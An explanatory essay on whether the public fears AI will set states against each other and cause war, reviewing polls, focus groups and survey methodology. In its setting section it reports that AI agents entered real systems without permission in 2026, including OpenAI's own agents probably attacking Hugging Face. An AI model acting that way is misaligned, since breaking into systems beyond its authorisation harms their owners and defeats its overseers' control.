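# Public fears that AI will set states against each other and lead to war

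## What is the fear that AI will set states against each other?

Some people who do not specialize in artificial intelligence (AI) or international security fear that AI will turn states against each other and that this could lead to war. They start by comparing AI with the internet, which no single country owns and which reaches nearly every country. AI has a broad meaning here. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) defines it as the science and technology of machines capable of sophisticated information processing. This includes face recognition and translation as well as the chatbots that most people now think of first.

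A convenient name for this line of reasoning is the argument from global reach. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. AI crosses borders as the internet does. People in one country can use a system that a company built in another, and its effects reach people who never chose it.
2. States want different things from AI: income, military strength, control over what their citizens read, protection from what other states do with it.
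3. No common rules bind them, and no authority stands above them that could impose any.
4. Their interests in AI therefore collide.
5. The collision can spread from AI into other matters, and in the end into war.

The claims about borders, aims and rules describe how things are, and evidence could support or refute each of them. The collision is inferred from all three together. A technology that reaches everywhere need not cause quarrels among states that want the same thing from it, or among states that want different things but keep to an agreement. The last step claims only that war is possible, not that it is likely.

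Suppose a company in one country releases an AI system that people abroad use to evade their government's censorship or break into the country's banks. That government wants the system withdrawn, but the company's own government wants the export earnings and sees no reason to help. No court has power over both, so the harmed government retaliates with whatever means it has, such as tariffs, arrests or a cyberattack, and the other government retaliates in turn.

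### The setting in late 2026

The United States and China are competing over AI while negotiating about it. In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described a new dialogue between the two governments on AI and warned that "our interests will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from their talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development.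 On 30 November Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks and asked for a US law to bind every developer, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, also entered real systems without permission in 2026. OpenAI says its own agents probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

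### Three other fears that surveys mix with this one

The fear that AI will set states against each other differs from fears about killer robots, terrorists, or machines that disobey their makers. Pollsters often put these fears in one list of dangers from AI.

The fear of autonomous weapons is about weapons that pick and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Someone can object to such weapons in a civil war, in the hands of the police, or in a war that began over territory rather than AI. States could also go to war over AI using only ordinary weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make this point about nuclear crises, where AI could add to the pressure to escalate first even if no autonomous system takes part in the fighting. The two fears overlap when a military system makes a mistake that starts or widens a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told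 VOA that concrete scenarios for how that would happen are still lacking.

With terrorists and criminals the danger comes from people outside government who want to do harm and find in AI a better tool for it, such as help with making a pathogen or a drone that finds its own way to a crowd. Governments can be on the same side here. Two states that agree on nothing else may both want to keep a pathogen out of such hands, so this fear does not depend on any collision of their interests. (States sometimes arm or shelter such groups, and then the line blurs.)

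Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. The threat then comes from the system itself, and the state that built it may lose as much as its rivals. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and many of them described an AI that "takes control". The same poll treated the development of AI and geopolitical rivalries as two separate worries, so its results can't show whether respondents who are anxious about both believe that one contributes to the other or have never thought of them together.

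Older questionnaires have a similar problem. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research mostly from North America and Europe, describes a 2023 survey in which YouGov and the AI Policy Institute asked about a thousand registered US voters how concerned they were about various risks, including AI that hacks government systems, creates a bioweapon, acts against human values, flies an unmanned military drone or causes human extinction. A foreign intelligence service could hack a government, but so could a gang or an AI system that nobody instructed to do it. In the same year, Public First asked Americans and Britons to choose from seven risks from advanced AI, including the creation of more dangerous military robots. Someone might pick the robots because they fear a rival army or because they fear the robots could turn on their owners. These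 items name the means of harm but not who would use it against whom, which a researcher studying the fear of war between states needs to know.

### What specialists call these things

Some terms from the study of war and of AI risk come up again and again in what follows.

In an *AI arms race*, states react to one another as they compete for military or strategic advantage through AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of those weapons put American forces at a disadvantage. An official in Beijing or Moscow could say the same about Washington. If each state also suspects that the others have already started, they will all build weapons they say they don't want. Such a race is not itself a war and may not lead to one.

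A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a state that wants early warning of a cyberattack has good reason to break into its rival's networks beforehand. A rival that discovers the intruder cannot easily tell whether it came to watch or to prepare an attack, and has the same reason to break into the first state's networks. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect AI to make it worse if, as many analysts worry, AI helps attackers more than defenders.

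Both ideas fall under *structural risk*, harm that arises from how AI changes the incentives of states and firms, with no accident or malicious user needed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set it apart from misuse, where a person does wrong with the technology, and from accident, where a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. Their historical illustration is the European railway system of 1914. On one well-known interpretation, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to bring on a war that many historians think came largely out of defensive decisions. The trains ran as their builders meant them to. (Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.)

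An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jerky ride would make their car look bad beside competitors'. The argument from global reach is also structural, since it blames the position that states are in and doesn't assume that anyone is malicious.

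The last two terms describe the size of a harm, not its cause. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse. *Existential risk* is narrower and covers only human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war between great powers could be catastrophic but still leave humanity able to recover. Someone can therefore fear such a war over AI without believing that AI could cause human extinction, and a survey question about extinction will not identify them.

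### How researchers measure opinion, and what they can learn about reasons

Most of what anyone knows about public opinion on AI comes from *closed questions*, where respondents choose among answers that the researcher wrote. These are good for counting. If 1,000 people are a truly random sample of a country, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}}\approx 0.031,$$

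or about three percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 250, say the young or the supporters of one party, the same formula gives about six points. It assumes random selection, though, and that is rare in this field. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify in a database of AI surveys, 18% used samples in which everyone had a known chance of selection, while 43% recruited people online and made no adjustment at all.

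Closed questions can also create opinions as well as record them, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. Respondents who have never thought about AI and war will usually still choose an answer, especially if "don't know" isn't an option. Dreksler and colleagues found that option in only 11% of the questions in the database. They also cite an Ipsos poll about a politician who did not exist, in which 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about him or her. The wording of a question, the questions before it and the other items on the list all affect the answers. Even an honest "very concerned" is ambiguous, because it can mean that the respondent expects the thing to happen or that it would be terrible if it did. A *prompted concern*, which the survey names for the respondent, is therefore weaker evidence than an *unprompted* one, which the respondent raises without being asked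 about it.

Answers to prompted survey questions are weakest as evidence of people's reasons. The same person could say yes when asked separately whether AI is a global technology, whether governments compete over it and whether war is becoming more likely. That person may believe that AI's global reach makes war more likely, but may equally expect war because of Taiwan or Ukraine and see AI as a separate subject.

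An *open question* lets people answer in their own words, so it can show which concerns they raise without prompting. Researchers in Germany asked almost 15,000 adults which issues related to AI had concerned them most in recent times, and allowed them to name none. According to a summary by Dreksler and colleagues, the most frequent ethical worry was whether people can or should control AI, followed by surveillance and privacy. Answers to open questions are often only a few words long, however, and a researcher who reads only "war" can't tell who the respondent thinks would fight or why. Researchers also can't assume that people who don't mention war are unafraid of it, because someone who mentions jobs first may fear war too.

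Researchers need to talk with people to learn how a belief leads to a fear. In an interview or a *focus group* (a guided discussion among a handful of people), the moderator can ask "why?" repeatedly, and participants can bring up comparisons that were not in any questionnaire, such as the one between AI and the internet. But a few dozen people cannot represent a country, and participants in a group may adopt a confident speaker's reasons as their own. Researchers also have little of this work to draw on. Dreksler and colleagues did not search for it systematically, but the interviews and focus groups they found were mostly about particular uses of AI, such as in hospitals and schools, and few were about AI in general. Some researchers have tried a related method, in which people write short stories about the future of chatbots and then explain them.

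In a *deliberative panel*, the organisers pick participants at random, usually so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and sex. The participants hear evidence, often from experts, and discuss it. Some panels also ask them the same survey questions before and after, to measure how their opinions changed. For example, the Belgian presidency of the Council of the European Union convened 60 people to make recommendations on AI, and their report covered global agreements among other subjects. A panel can show which considerations people find convincing once they have heard them. It is a poor guide to current public opinion, because by the end its members have heard far more about AI than most people have, and the choice of speakers influences their conclusions.

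All four methods have so far been used mostly to study this fear in rich countries, although it concerns relations among all states. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, about three quarters of the questions went only to people in the Global North, and fewer than a tenth went only to people in the Global South.

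## How common is the fear of war between states over AI?

Very few people mention conflict between states when interviewers ask them an open-ended question about what worries them about AI. Many more express worry when pollsters ask specifically about runaway weapons, world war or human extinction. Any estimate of how common the fear is therefore depends a good deal on the question asked, and no pollster seems to have asked about exactly this fear.

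### What people raise without a prompt

The largest collection of unprompted answers comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account for Claude, its AI model, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer first asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in any way "contrary to your vision or what you value". Other programs built on Claude then sorted the worries into categories, and one interview could fall into several.

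About 2% of the respondents, or some 1,600 people, raised geopolitics. Existential risk came up in 6.7% of the interviews and malicious use in 13%. The most common worries were that AI is unreliable (27%) and that it would affect jobs and the economy (22%). Around 11% had no worry at all, and these people tended to compare AI to electricity or the internet, although the argument from global reach starts from the same comparison with the internet.

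The 2% probably leaves out some people who fear war, because Anthropic's malicious use category covers weapons, bioweapons and autonomous military applications as well as scams, fraud and hacking. One British respondent in that category feared that once no human has to decide to harm someone, people will do more harm and sleep better. The respondent may well have had war in mind, but didn't say who would be fighting whom. If every answer about war between states went into either geopolitics or malicious use, the share can't be higher than 15%, and it is probably much lower because malicious use includes so many other fears.

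Figures this small are also sensitive to sorting mistakes. If the program wrongly put 1% of the unrelated interviews into geopolitics, those mistakes would make up about half of the 2%. If it instead missed half of the genuine cases, the real share would be 4%. The counting rules also affect the figures, even for common worries. Unreliability is at 27% when Anthropic counts answers to the question about concerns, and at 37% when it counts any substantive comment on the subject anywhere in the interview.

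These people also don't represent the world's population. They all use Claude, they chose to take part, and nearly half of them live in North America or Western Europe. The order of the questions may also have affected their answers. Someone who has just wished for help with paperwork will probably think more about what could spoil that help than about what two governments might do to each other.

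In an April 2023 poll of Americans by the polling firm YouGov, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. So the sample is certainly biased, but it isn't obvious in which direction.

Canadian polling offers a small check on evidence from AI users. Canada's defence ministry surveyed 2,318 people and asked an open question about the biggest threat to the country's security or sovereignty. According to Western Standard's *DND poll finds more Canadians see Trump as top security threat*, 19% named the American president, 15% named Canada's closeness to the United States, and 1% named China or Russia. The newspaper does not list AI among the answers. Yet *Canadian Views on Defence, Security, and Sovereignty* (2026), a presentation to the Canadian Global Affairs Institute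 in June, ranks AI, cyberattacks and economic coercion above traditional military threats. Both results can be true if the second comes from asking people to rate each threat on a list, as such rankings usually do.

### What people say when a pollster names the danger

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult US citizens on 14–16 August 2025 to pick up to three things most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and a meteor or asteroid with 22%. Robots or AI came fifth with 16%. The margin of error was 3.8 points. The figure for AI was 21% among people under 30 and 11% among those 65 and over.

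The poll listed AI and nuclear war as separate options. Someone who expects rivalry over AI to lead governments into a nuclear war would reasonably tick "nuclear war" and might not tick AI as well, so the poll wouldn't record AI's part in their fear. The 16% may therefore be the wrong measure of how many people fear a war over AI, since an unknown part of the 55% also holds that fear.

Later in the same questionnaire, YouGov came closer to the fear of war between states when it asked whether AI has had a positive or negative impact on "international peace and security". Of the Americans surveyed, 36% said negative, 14% said positive, 28% saw no real impact and 23% didn't know. More said negative about job security (58%) and about news and the media (49%). The question covers AI's impact so far rather than what it might lead to. "Peace and security" is also a broad phrase, and respondents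 could have been thinking of drones in Ukraine, hackers or terrorists.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 52% of American adults were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The poll was taken in September, after a summer of news about AI agents that had broken into real systems. The result counts against the idea that the public thinks of AI danger mainly as a machine revolt. It is weak evidence of fear of war between states, though, because "humans" covers terrorists and fraudsters as well as national leaders.

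Public First's June 2026 survey of 15 countries went beyond rich ones to include Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Zhang and Johnson report that just over a third of respondents put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The common fears were an AI taking control, job losses and misuse by bad actors.

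Many of the same respondents do see a contest between countries. In 11 of the 15, people tended to think that China leads in AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026). But people can believe that countries are competing over AI without expecting them to go to war. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June about another international effect of AI, and 51% said it would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, a fear about inequality that need not involve fighting.

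### Surveys about war that mention AI, or don't

Polls about war usually include AI as one item in a longer list of threats. Every autumn Ipsos surveys about 30 countries for the Halifax International Security Forum, a yearly conference on defence. Ipsos (2025) surveyed 23,586 adults from 19 September to 3 October 2025 and asked whether each of several threats was real in the next twelve months. 62% said yes for an AI-based defence system that breaks free of human control and becomes a threat to humanity, and 52% said yes for armed conflict between their own country and another. In the next round, published on 24 November 2026, Ipsos (2026) reported that the figure for the AI defence system was 66% and described it as one of the fastest-growing fears in the survey.

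Surprisingly, more people expect a runaway weapons system within a year than an ordinary war. This may be partly because the war has to involve the respondent's own country, while the defence system could belong to anyone. A Swede or a New Zealander also has some idea of how likely an invasion is but very little basis for judging the risk from a rogue defence system, so those who call it a "real threat" may just mean that it sounds alarming. In any case, the fear is of losing control of the system, and states are involved only as its owners.

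Ipsos also asks people, without mentioning AI, whether they expect that in the next 25 years "we could see another world conflict involving superpowers" like the two world wars. In 2026, 64% agreed. The wording quoted here is from a separate press release (Ipsos, 2025). Even someone who thinks such a war is unlikely may agree that we "could see" one.

In February 2026, Public First asked more than 10,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany how likely a third world war was within five years. In the United States, 46% called it likely or very likely, up from 38% a year earlier, and in Britain 43% did, up from 30%, according to *Zachód obawia się III wojny światowej. Wyniki międzynarodowego sondażu niepokoją*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Europeans in the survey saw Russia as the greatest threat to peace, while many Canadians named US policies.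 Fear of a great war is therefore common and has grown, but people have many reasons for it that are unrelated to AI.

These surveys represent people outside the West less well than their long lists of countries suggest. The 30 countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey include neither China nor Russia, a gap that matters when studying fears about great powers. The Indian sample of about 2,200 people was urban. In Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Türkiye and eight other countries, respondents were more urban, better educated or richer than the general population. Ipsos also gives every country the same weight in its average, so Ireland counts as much as India.

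The Munich Security Index, a yearly ranking of what people see as risks to their country, does survey people in China. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Report 2026* (2026) describes samples of around 1,000 people in each of the G7 countries and in Brazil, India, China and South Africa. The researchers ask five questions about each risk and weight the answers equally in one score, which is more careful than only asking people how worried they are. Brandsit's *New threat hierarchy*, published on a trade website, reports that robots and AI have climbed twelve places in the ranking in five years. But the index lists AI and individual countries as separate risks, so it can't show whether anyone connects them. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index* (2025) acknowledges that the Chinese answers need special caution, because people in an autocracy may not feel free to give their real views.

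Attitudes to some kinds of AI differ little from country to country. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) compared attitudes in 29 countries to AI and jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation, and the rest was between individuals in the same country. Fear of war could easily vary more between countries, since Poland, for example, is much closer to a war than Portugal.

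### How the question changes the answer

YouGov's 2023 work is useful because the firm tested its own questions. In early April it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% said very or somewhat. Critics objected that questions earlier in the survey had primed people by mentioning AI overtaking human intelligence and "profound risks to society and humanity". So between 7 and 11 April YouGov asked another 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about risks later, listed AI among eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which one in ten did. Again, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

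That suggests the order of questions had little effect on the answers, but naming a cause may have raised concern. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% of people said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When it later asked about the human race ending through nuclear weapons or through a world war, 66% said the same of each.

If these answers were probabilities, that would be a mistake in logic. Every case in which nuclear weapons end humanity is also a case in which humanity ends, so

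$$P(\text{extinction by nuclear weapons})\le P(\text{extinction by any cause}).$$

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and YouGov offers it as the explanation. People judge a specific story more likely than the outcome it contains because the details make the story easier to imagine. For AI, the gap between 46% and 43% is no bigger than the poll's margin of error of about 3 points, but for nuclear weapons and world war the gap is 23 points, far too large to be due to chance.

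The label may be a little harsh, because concern isn't the same as probability. Someone can be calm about humanity ending in the distant future and still dread a nuclear war that could come next year. Some respondents may simply not have thought of nuclear weapons until they read the question. Either way, pollsters should expect more worry when they name a vivid cause. The question "How concerned are you that AI will lead to a war between major powers?" names both a cause and a vivid outcome, so a high figure would be hard to interpret without a comparison.

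The format matters at least as much. The following figures are about AI as a threat to human survival, the only fear that enough pollsters have measured to allow a comparison.

| Source | Date | What respondents did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | December 2025 | Described in their own words how AI could go against what they value; a program counted mentions of existential risk | 6.7% |
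| YouGov | August 2025 | Picked up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list | 16% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | Rated their concern that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Rated their concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Some of the spread must be real change, because AI in September 2026 could do far more than in April 2023 and the news about it was worse. Anthropic's respondents were also a different population from the American adults in the other three rows. But time can't explain why YouGov got 46% in 2023 and 16% two years later, when AI had become more capable, whereas the question format can. In 2023 people could worry about everything on the list, and one in ten worried about all nine causes. In 2025 they could choose only three, and many of those choices went to nuclear war, climate change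 and pandemics. Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with, since something that "could potentially threaten" survival need not end it.

Changing a question's wording doesn't always change the answers. YouGov also split its 2023 sample at random into three groups and asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% among people shown no arguments, 61% among those shown a warning from more than 1,000 technology leaders who had called for the pause, and 60% among those shown both the warning and critics' objections. Each group had about 333 people, which gives a margin of error of more than five points, so these differences could be chance. People seem to have already had views on the pause that a sentence of argument changed little, if at all.

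A vaguer question about AI can get more optimistic answers. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that, in the same autumn as Quinnipiac's 73% result, Gallup found more optimism than concern across 37 countries. The two results are compatible, because someone can be glad of AI at work and still tell a pollster that it might threaten humanity.

### The missing question

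None of these polls asks people whether AI makes war between states more likely. The answers to separate questions do allow a rough calculation. If the same people answered both of the 2026 Ipsos questions, then 66% saw an AI defence system as a possible threat to humanity and 64% expected a conflict between global powers. The two groups must overlap by at least

$$66\%+64\%-100\%=30\%,$$

and by at most 64%. So somewhere between three and six people in ten, on average across the countries, hold both beliefs. How many of them think that the one has anything to do with the other, the survey can't tell.

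A better poll could split its sample at random, as YouGov does. One half would say how likely a war between major powers is in the next 25 years, then explain in their own words what would cause it. The other half would say how likely such a war is *because of AI*. A war caused by AI can't be more likely than a war from any cause, so if the second half gave a higher figure, the difference would show how much of the worry came from naming AI. The first half's explanations would show how many people think of AI unprompted.

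Such a poll would also need a clear "don't know" option. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), a survey of 37 countries, found that around four in ten adults or more in some middle-income countries were unsure how AI would affect jobs, which is probably the most familiar subject in the debate. More would presumably be unsure about AI and war.

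The argument from global reach is even harder to poll, because respondents would have to judge each of its steps and not only the last one, war. No pollster appears to have asked people in any country about the whole argument. In China and India, whose governments would have to join any common rules, no public survey seems to cover even the last step.

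## How do people get from a global technology to a war?

In the few studies that record what people say about AI and war in their own words, nobody seems to make the whole argument from AI's global reach to war, though parts of it appear. People take it for granted that their country has enemies, some complain that rivals wouldn't be bound by any rule, and a few expect AI to start a war or make one worse. But the published answers contain almost nothing about states quarrelling over AI itself. When people describe how a war would begin, they mostly describe a machine making a mistake.

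Researchers publish only a small part of what participants tell them, so participants may have expressed ideas that don't appear in the quotations. Most of the researchers had also brought up weapons or danger themselves, so much of the concern they recorded was prompted.

### Borders and rivals

The argument starts from the claim that AI crosses borders, which is the part of it that people voice least. For *Reflection of its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups talked mainly about ethics and about what separates humans from machines. When they discussed ethics, they saw AI as something that people make and use. Someone who thinks of AI as an imitation person or as a tool has no particular reason to think about borders.

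People compare AI with older technologies, but they draw other conclusions from the comparison. One French survey respondent wrote that "like any digital tools, AI will be misused for malicious purposes". The survey was for *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024). YouGov put ten questions, half of them open, to about 500 adults in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23. The researchers had also planned to include China and Russia, but YouGov did not get legal approval from the authorities there. In Anthropic's interviews, the people without worries tended to be the ones who likened AI to the internet. The first step of the argument is therefore an observer's reconstruction, which would make sense of what people say later but which they don't state themselves.

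There is better evidence for the second step, that states want different things from AI, though people assume this more often than they state it. *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2024) reports on four online focus groups held in Britain in May 2022, with 20 people aged 18 to 70. In a discussion of how much the public should know about military AI, one participant thought such systems were pointless once "the enemy is aware" of them. Another did not want "the other side knowing everything", and accepted that this meant keeping it from the public too. Neither participant is quoted explaining who the enemy was. Both took for granted an enemy that AI had to be hidden from, whereas in the argument from global reach AI itself causes the conflict.

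American conservatives came closer to describing a contest over AI itself. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The conservatives worried more than the liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States. The script had called for stronger export controls on AI chips, so at least their concern about chips was prompted.

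Three and a half years earlier, the Americans in Bode and colleagues' survey did not mention China or any other state when asked what stories about AI in war leave out. The researchers found this notable because competition between great powers was by then central again to US foreign policy. The news may have changed people's minds since, or the difference may come from the Engagious script and from looking at conservatives separately.

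Some Indian and Japanese respondents ranked their own countries against others in AI, describing India as "just a beginner" and Japan as "still behind". They were treating AI as something nations compete in, but they weren't predicting whether those nations would quarrel.

### Rules

People express the third step, that no common rules bind states, more plainly than any other. According to Engagious, some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated its own AI, nothing would require China to do the same. The outline of the script lists six government measures, none of them a treaty, so the men may well have raised this themselves. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement. However, their reported worry was that only America would be restrained, and it did not extend to war.

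A participant in Estonia made the same complaint without naming a country: "Some countries agree not to develop at all, but others still continue." *Lay representations of artificial intelligence and autonomous military machines* (Wagner, Viidalepp and colleagues, 2023) reports the remark from six focus groups totalling 53 people. Before the discussion, participants watched a one-minute film of a small armed vehicle on tracks firing at an enemy vehicle. Another participant asked for agreements on unmanned vehicles like those on nuclear weapons. An Indian respondent in Bode and colleagues' study wanted an "international regulatory body".

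One Japanese answer in the same survey links a lack of rules to war, saying that "without regulation, the war will expand rapidly and become more like a game". This is the closest match to the argument from global reach in any of these studies. But the answer seems to describe a war that is already under way, which the lack of rules makes bigger but didn't cause. The questionnaire had also just asked about regulating weaponised AI, which may have prompted the mention of regulation. This is also only one translated answer from a sample of 508.

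### How the war starts

In the British groups, several people said that errors by AI could lead to unplanned conflict, even nuclear war. A participant in the group of people in their thirties welcomed early-warning systems for missiles heading towards Britain, provided the system was correct. Hadlington and colleagues separately quote someone in the same group as saying that, if the system was incorrect, "we've now inadvertently started a nuclear war based on a machine". An older participant was frightened by the idea of a nuclear bomb that no human could stop once the machine was set.

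These people fear a war that could start without the earlier steps. States wouldn't have to want different things from AI, and none would have to break or refuse a rule. Two states that both wanted peace could still end up at war if one of them had a faulty computer.

Other people blame individuals for the danger. Many Americans in the survey by Bode and colleagues feared AI in the wrong hands, and one wrote that "one powerful person having control of weaponised AI could be very dangerous". French respondents wrote about power-hungry people and humanity's long record of finding ways to kill. These fears can include a national leader starting a war, but the fault then lies in the leader's character rather than in the situation states face.

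People often take the war as given and discuss what AI would do in it. One Estonian hoped that a war of robots against robots would end quickly. Another replied that if the country lost its robots, "the enemies would soon be at our door anyway". Indian respondents were more hopeful than the others about AI in war, and one expected it to help the army in "protecting our people from the war". So there is evidence for the last step in that people connect AI with war, but the clash over AI that is supposed to lead to war is a reconstruction.

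Part of the reason may be the questions the researchers asked. The British moderators asked whether people trusted AI in defence and when they would accept its use. People who are asked whether they trust a machine will probably talk about it going wrong. A question about how AI might change relations with other countries could well have brought out the missing step, but nobody in these studies seems to have asked it.

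Many people may also have no chain of reasoning to report. Bode and colleagues asked respondents to explain whether and how popular stories had influenced their views on regulating weaponised AI. Among Japanese respondents, 76% said they didn't know, as did 58% of the French, 50% of the Indians and 42% of the Americans. The question was hard and came last in the survey, and some respondents were plainly tired of it. About 15% of the Indian answers were invalid, including text pasted from the internet and some that looked machine-written. Even so, the responses give little reason to think that the public has worked through all five steps from the technology to war.

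### What could fill the gap

If people don't reason from AI's global reach to war, they must connect the two in some other way. We would expect them to say different things depending on what that connection is.

| Explanation | What people should mention | Would the same war come without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from global reach | AI's reach, quarrels over it, missing rules | No |
| Folk realism | Rivals, power, nobody to enforce a promise | Quite possibly, over something else |
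| Images from films and news | Machines that rebel or misfire | No |
| Dread | Mass death and loss of control, whoever causes them | No clear answer |
| Wars in the news | Current wars and current enemies | Yes |

The question in the last column would best distinguish between the explanations, but no researcher appears to have asked it. What people mention is weaker evidence, because one person can be thinking of both a film and a real enemy.

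### Folk realism

Realism, in international relations, is the theory that states pursue their own power and interests because no government stands above them to protect them. For decades, realist scholars believed that the American public disliked this view and that governments followed it despite the voters. Drezner (2008), in *The Realist Tradition in American Public Opinion*, calls this the "anti-realist assumption". He reviewed about three decades of surveys and experiments on foreign policy priorities, the use of force and foreign economic policy. He found that Americans were at least as comfortable with power politics as with liberal internationalism, the view that law, trade and institutions can restrain states' pursuit of power.

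Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw then asked how ordinary people come to think like realists. Their 2012 article *Folk Realism*, which Poliscidata's *Fear, Uncertainty, and Folk Realism* summarises, has two parts. They first measured realist attitudes among Americans, such as putting the national interest first and distrusting idealistic interventions. These attitudes correlated with certain personality traits, wider views on foreign policy and knowledge of politics, which suggested that they formed a belief system more than a set of separate opinions.

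The second part was a laboratory experiment. Kertzer and McGraw varied how much they told participants about a foreign-policy conflict, leaving some more uncertain than others. Uncertainty has a large role in realist theory because a government that can't know what its neighbour intends has to prepare for the worst. If individuals work the same way, those who knew less should have become more realist. But people who already thought like realists responded differently from idealists, and fear mattered more than it does in many realist theories.

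Folk realists already believe that states are selfish and that nobody can enforce promises between them, so if they hear that China is building powerful AI, they could fill in the second and third steps toward war themselves. Idealists hearing the same news might think of a treaty first. The conservative men in the Engagious groups sound like realists when they say that nothing will bind China, and like idealists when they ask for a binding agreement. However, Drezner's research and Kertzer and McGraw's were both about Americans, and neither was about AI. Because fear also plays a part, it is unclear whether people expect war because they are realists or reach for realist reasons because they are already afraid.

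Realists think states without a common authority can stay at peace for long periods because rivals balance or deter one another, and they usually advise caution about using force. People who conclude that the lack of a common authority will lead to war have added a belief of their own, perhaps that leaders are reckless or that AI will upset the balance.

In a thesis at the University of Kansas, Danielle Snider tested the popular idea that folk realists see the world more clearly than other people. She gave participants a true-or-false quiz about past US interventions abroad, and those who supported a realist foreign policy tended to know less of the history. The quiz is an odd way to judge who is right about the future of AI, but the result counts against treating the public's realism as wisdom gained from experience.

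### Images from films and news

The theory of *collective symbolic coping* describes how people talk about a new technology they don't understand. Wagner and colleagues set out four stages. In *awareness*, a large part of the public notices the technology and the media take it up. In *divergence*, many images of it circulate, some of them fantastic. In *convergence*, these narrow to a few that people find fitting. In *normalisation*, the technology becomes ordinary. With genetically modified food, the image was a natural tomato corrupted by artificial genes. People can use such an image to follow the news and join a conversation even if it is inaccurate.

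Applied to AI and war, the theory would mean that people have a mental picture in place of a step-by-step argument. The British groups gave it some support. "We get our opinions from what we get in films," one participant said, and another could no longer tell real military systems from fictional ones seen on screen. When Bode and colleagues asked what their list of stories left out, more than a quarter of Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly films such as the science-fiction hit *Robot*. More than half of the Indians and Americans surveyed said that popular culture had influenced their thinking on whether to regulate weaponised AI.

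A war that starts by machine error is also a film plot. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer nearly starts one because it can't tell a game from reality. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the machines fire American missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill their enemies at home. None of the British participants is recorded as mentioning either film, but their fear of a program starting a nuclear war is much closer to these stories than to any account of states' competing interests.

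Other findings suggest that films' influence should not be overstated. Bode and colleagues asked which of four kinds of story had influenced respondents most. In all four countries, the most common choice was AI as a source of smarter weapons. A machine uprising came second except in Japan, where a third of respondents said that none of the stories had influenced them. Malicious humans and unreliable machines stood out in the open answers, and the researchers concluded that the *Terminator* image may matter less than people assume. The Americans in Engagious' August groups brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, but only after hearing a script that mentioned Hollywood and science fiction.

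Still pictures in the news might work in a similar way. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024), a post from the research project behind the four-country survey, argues that certain images of military AI can shape people's perceptions and misperceptions of it. Testing this would require showing different pictures to different people.

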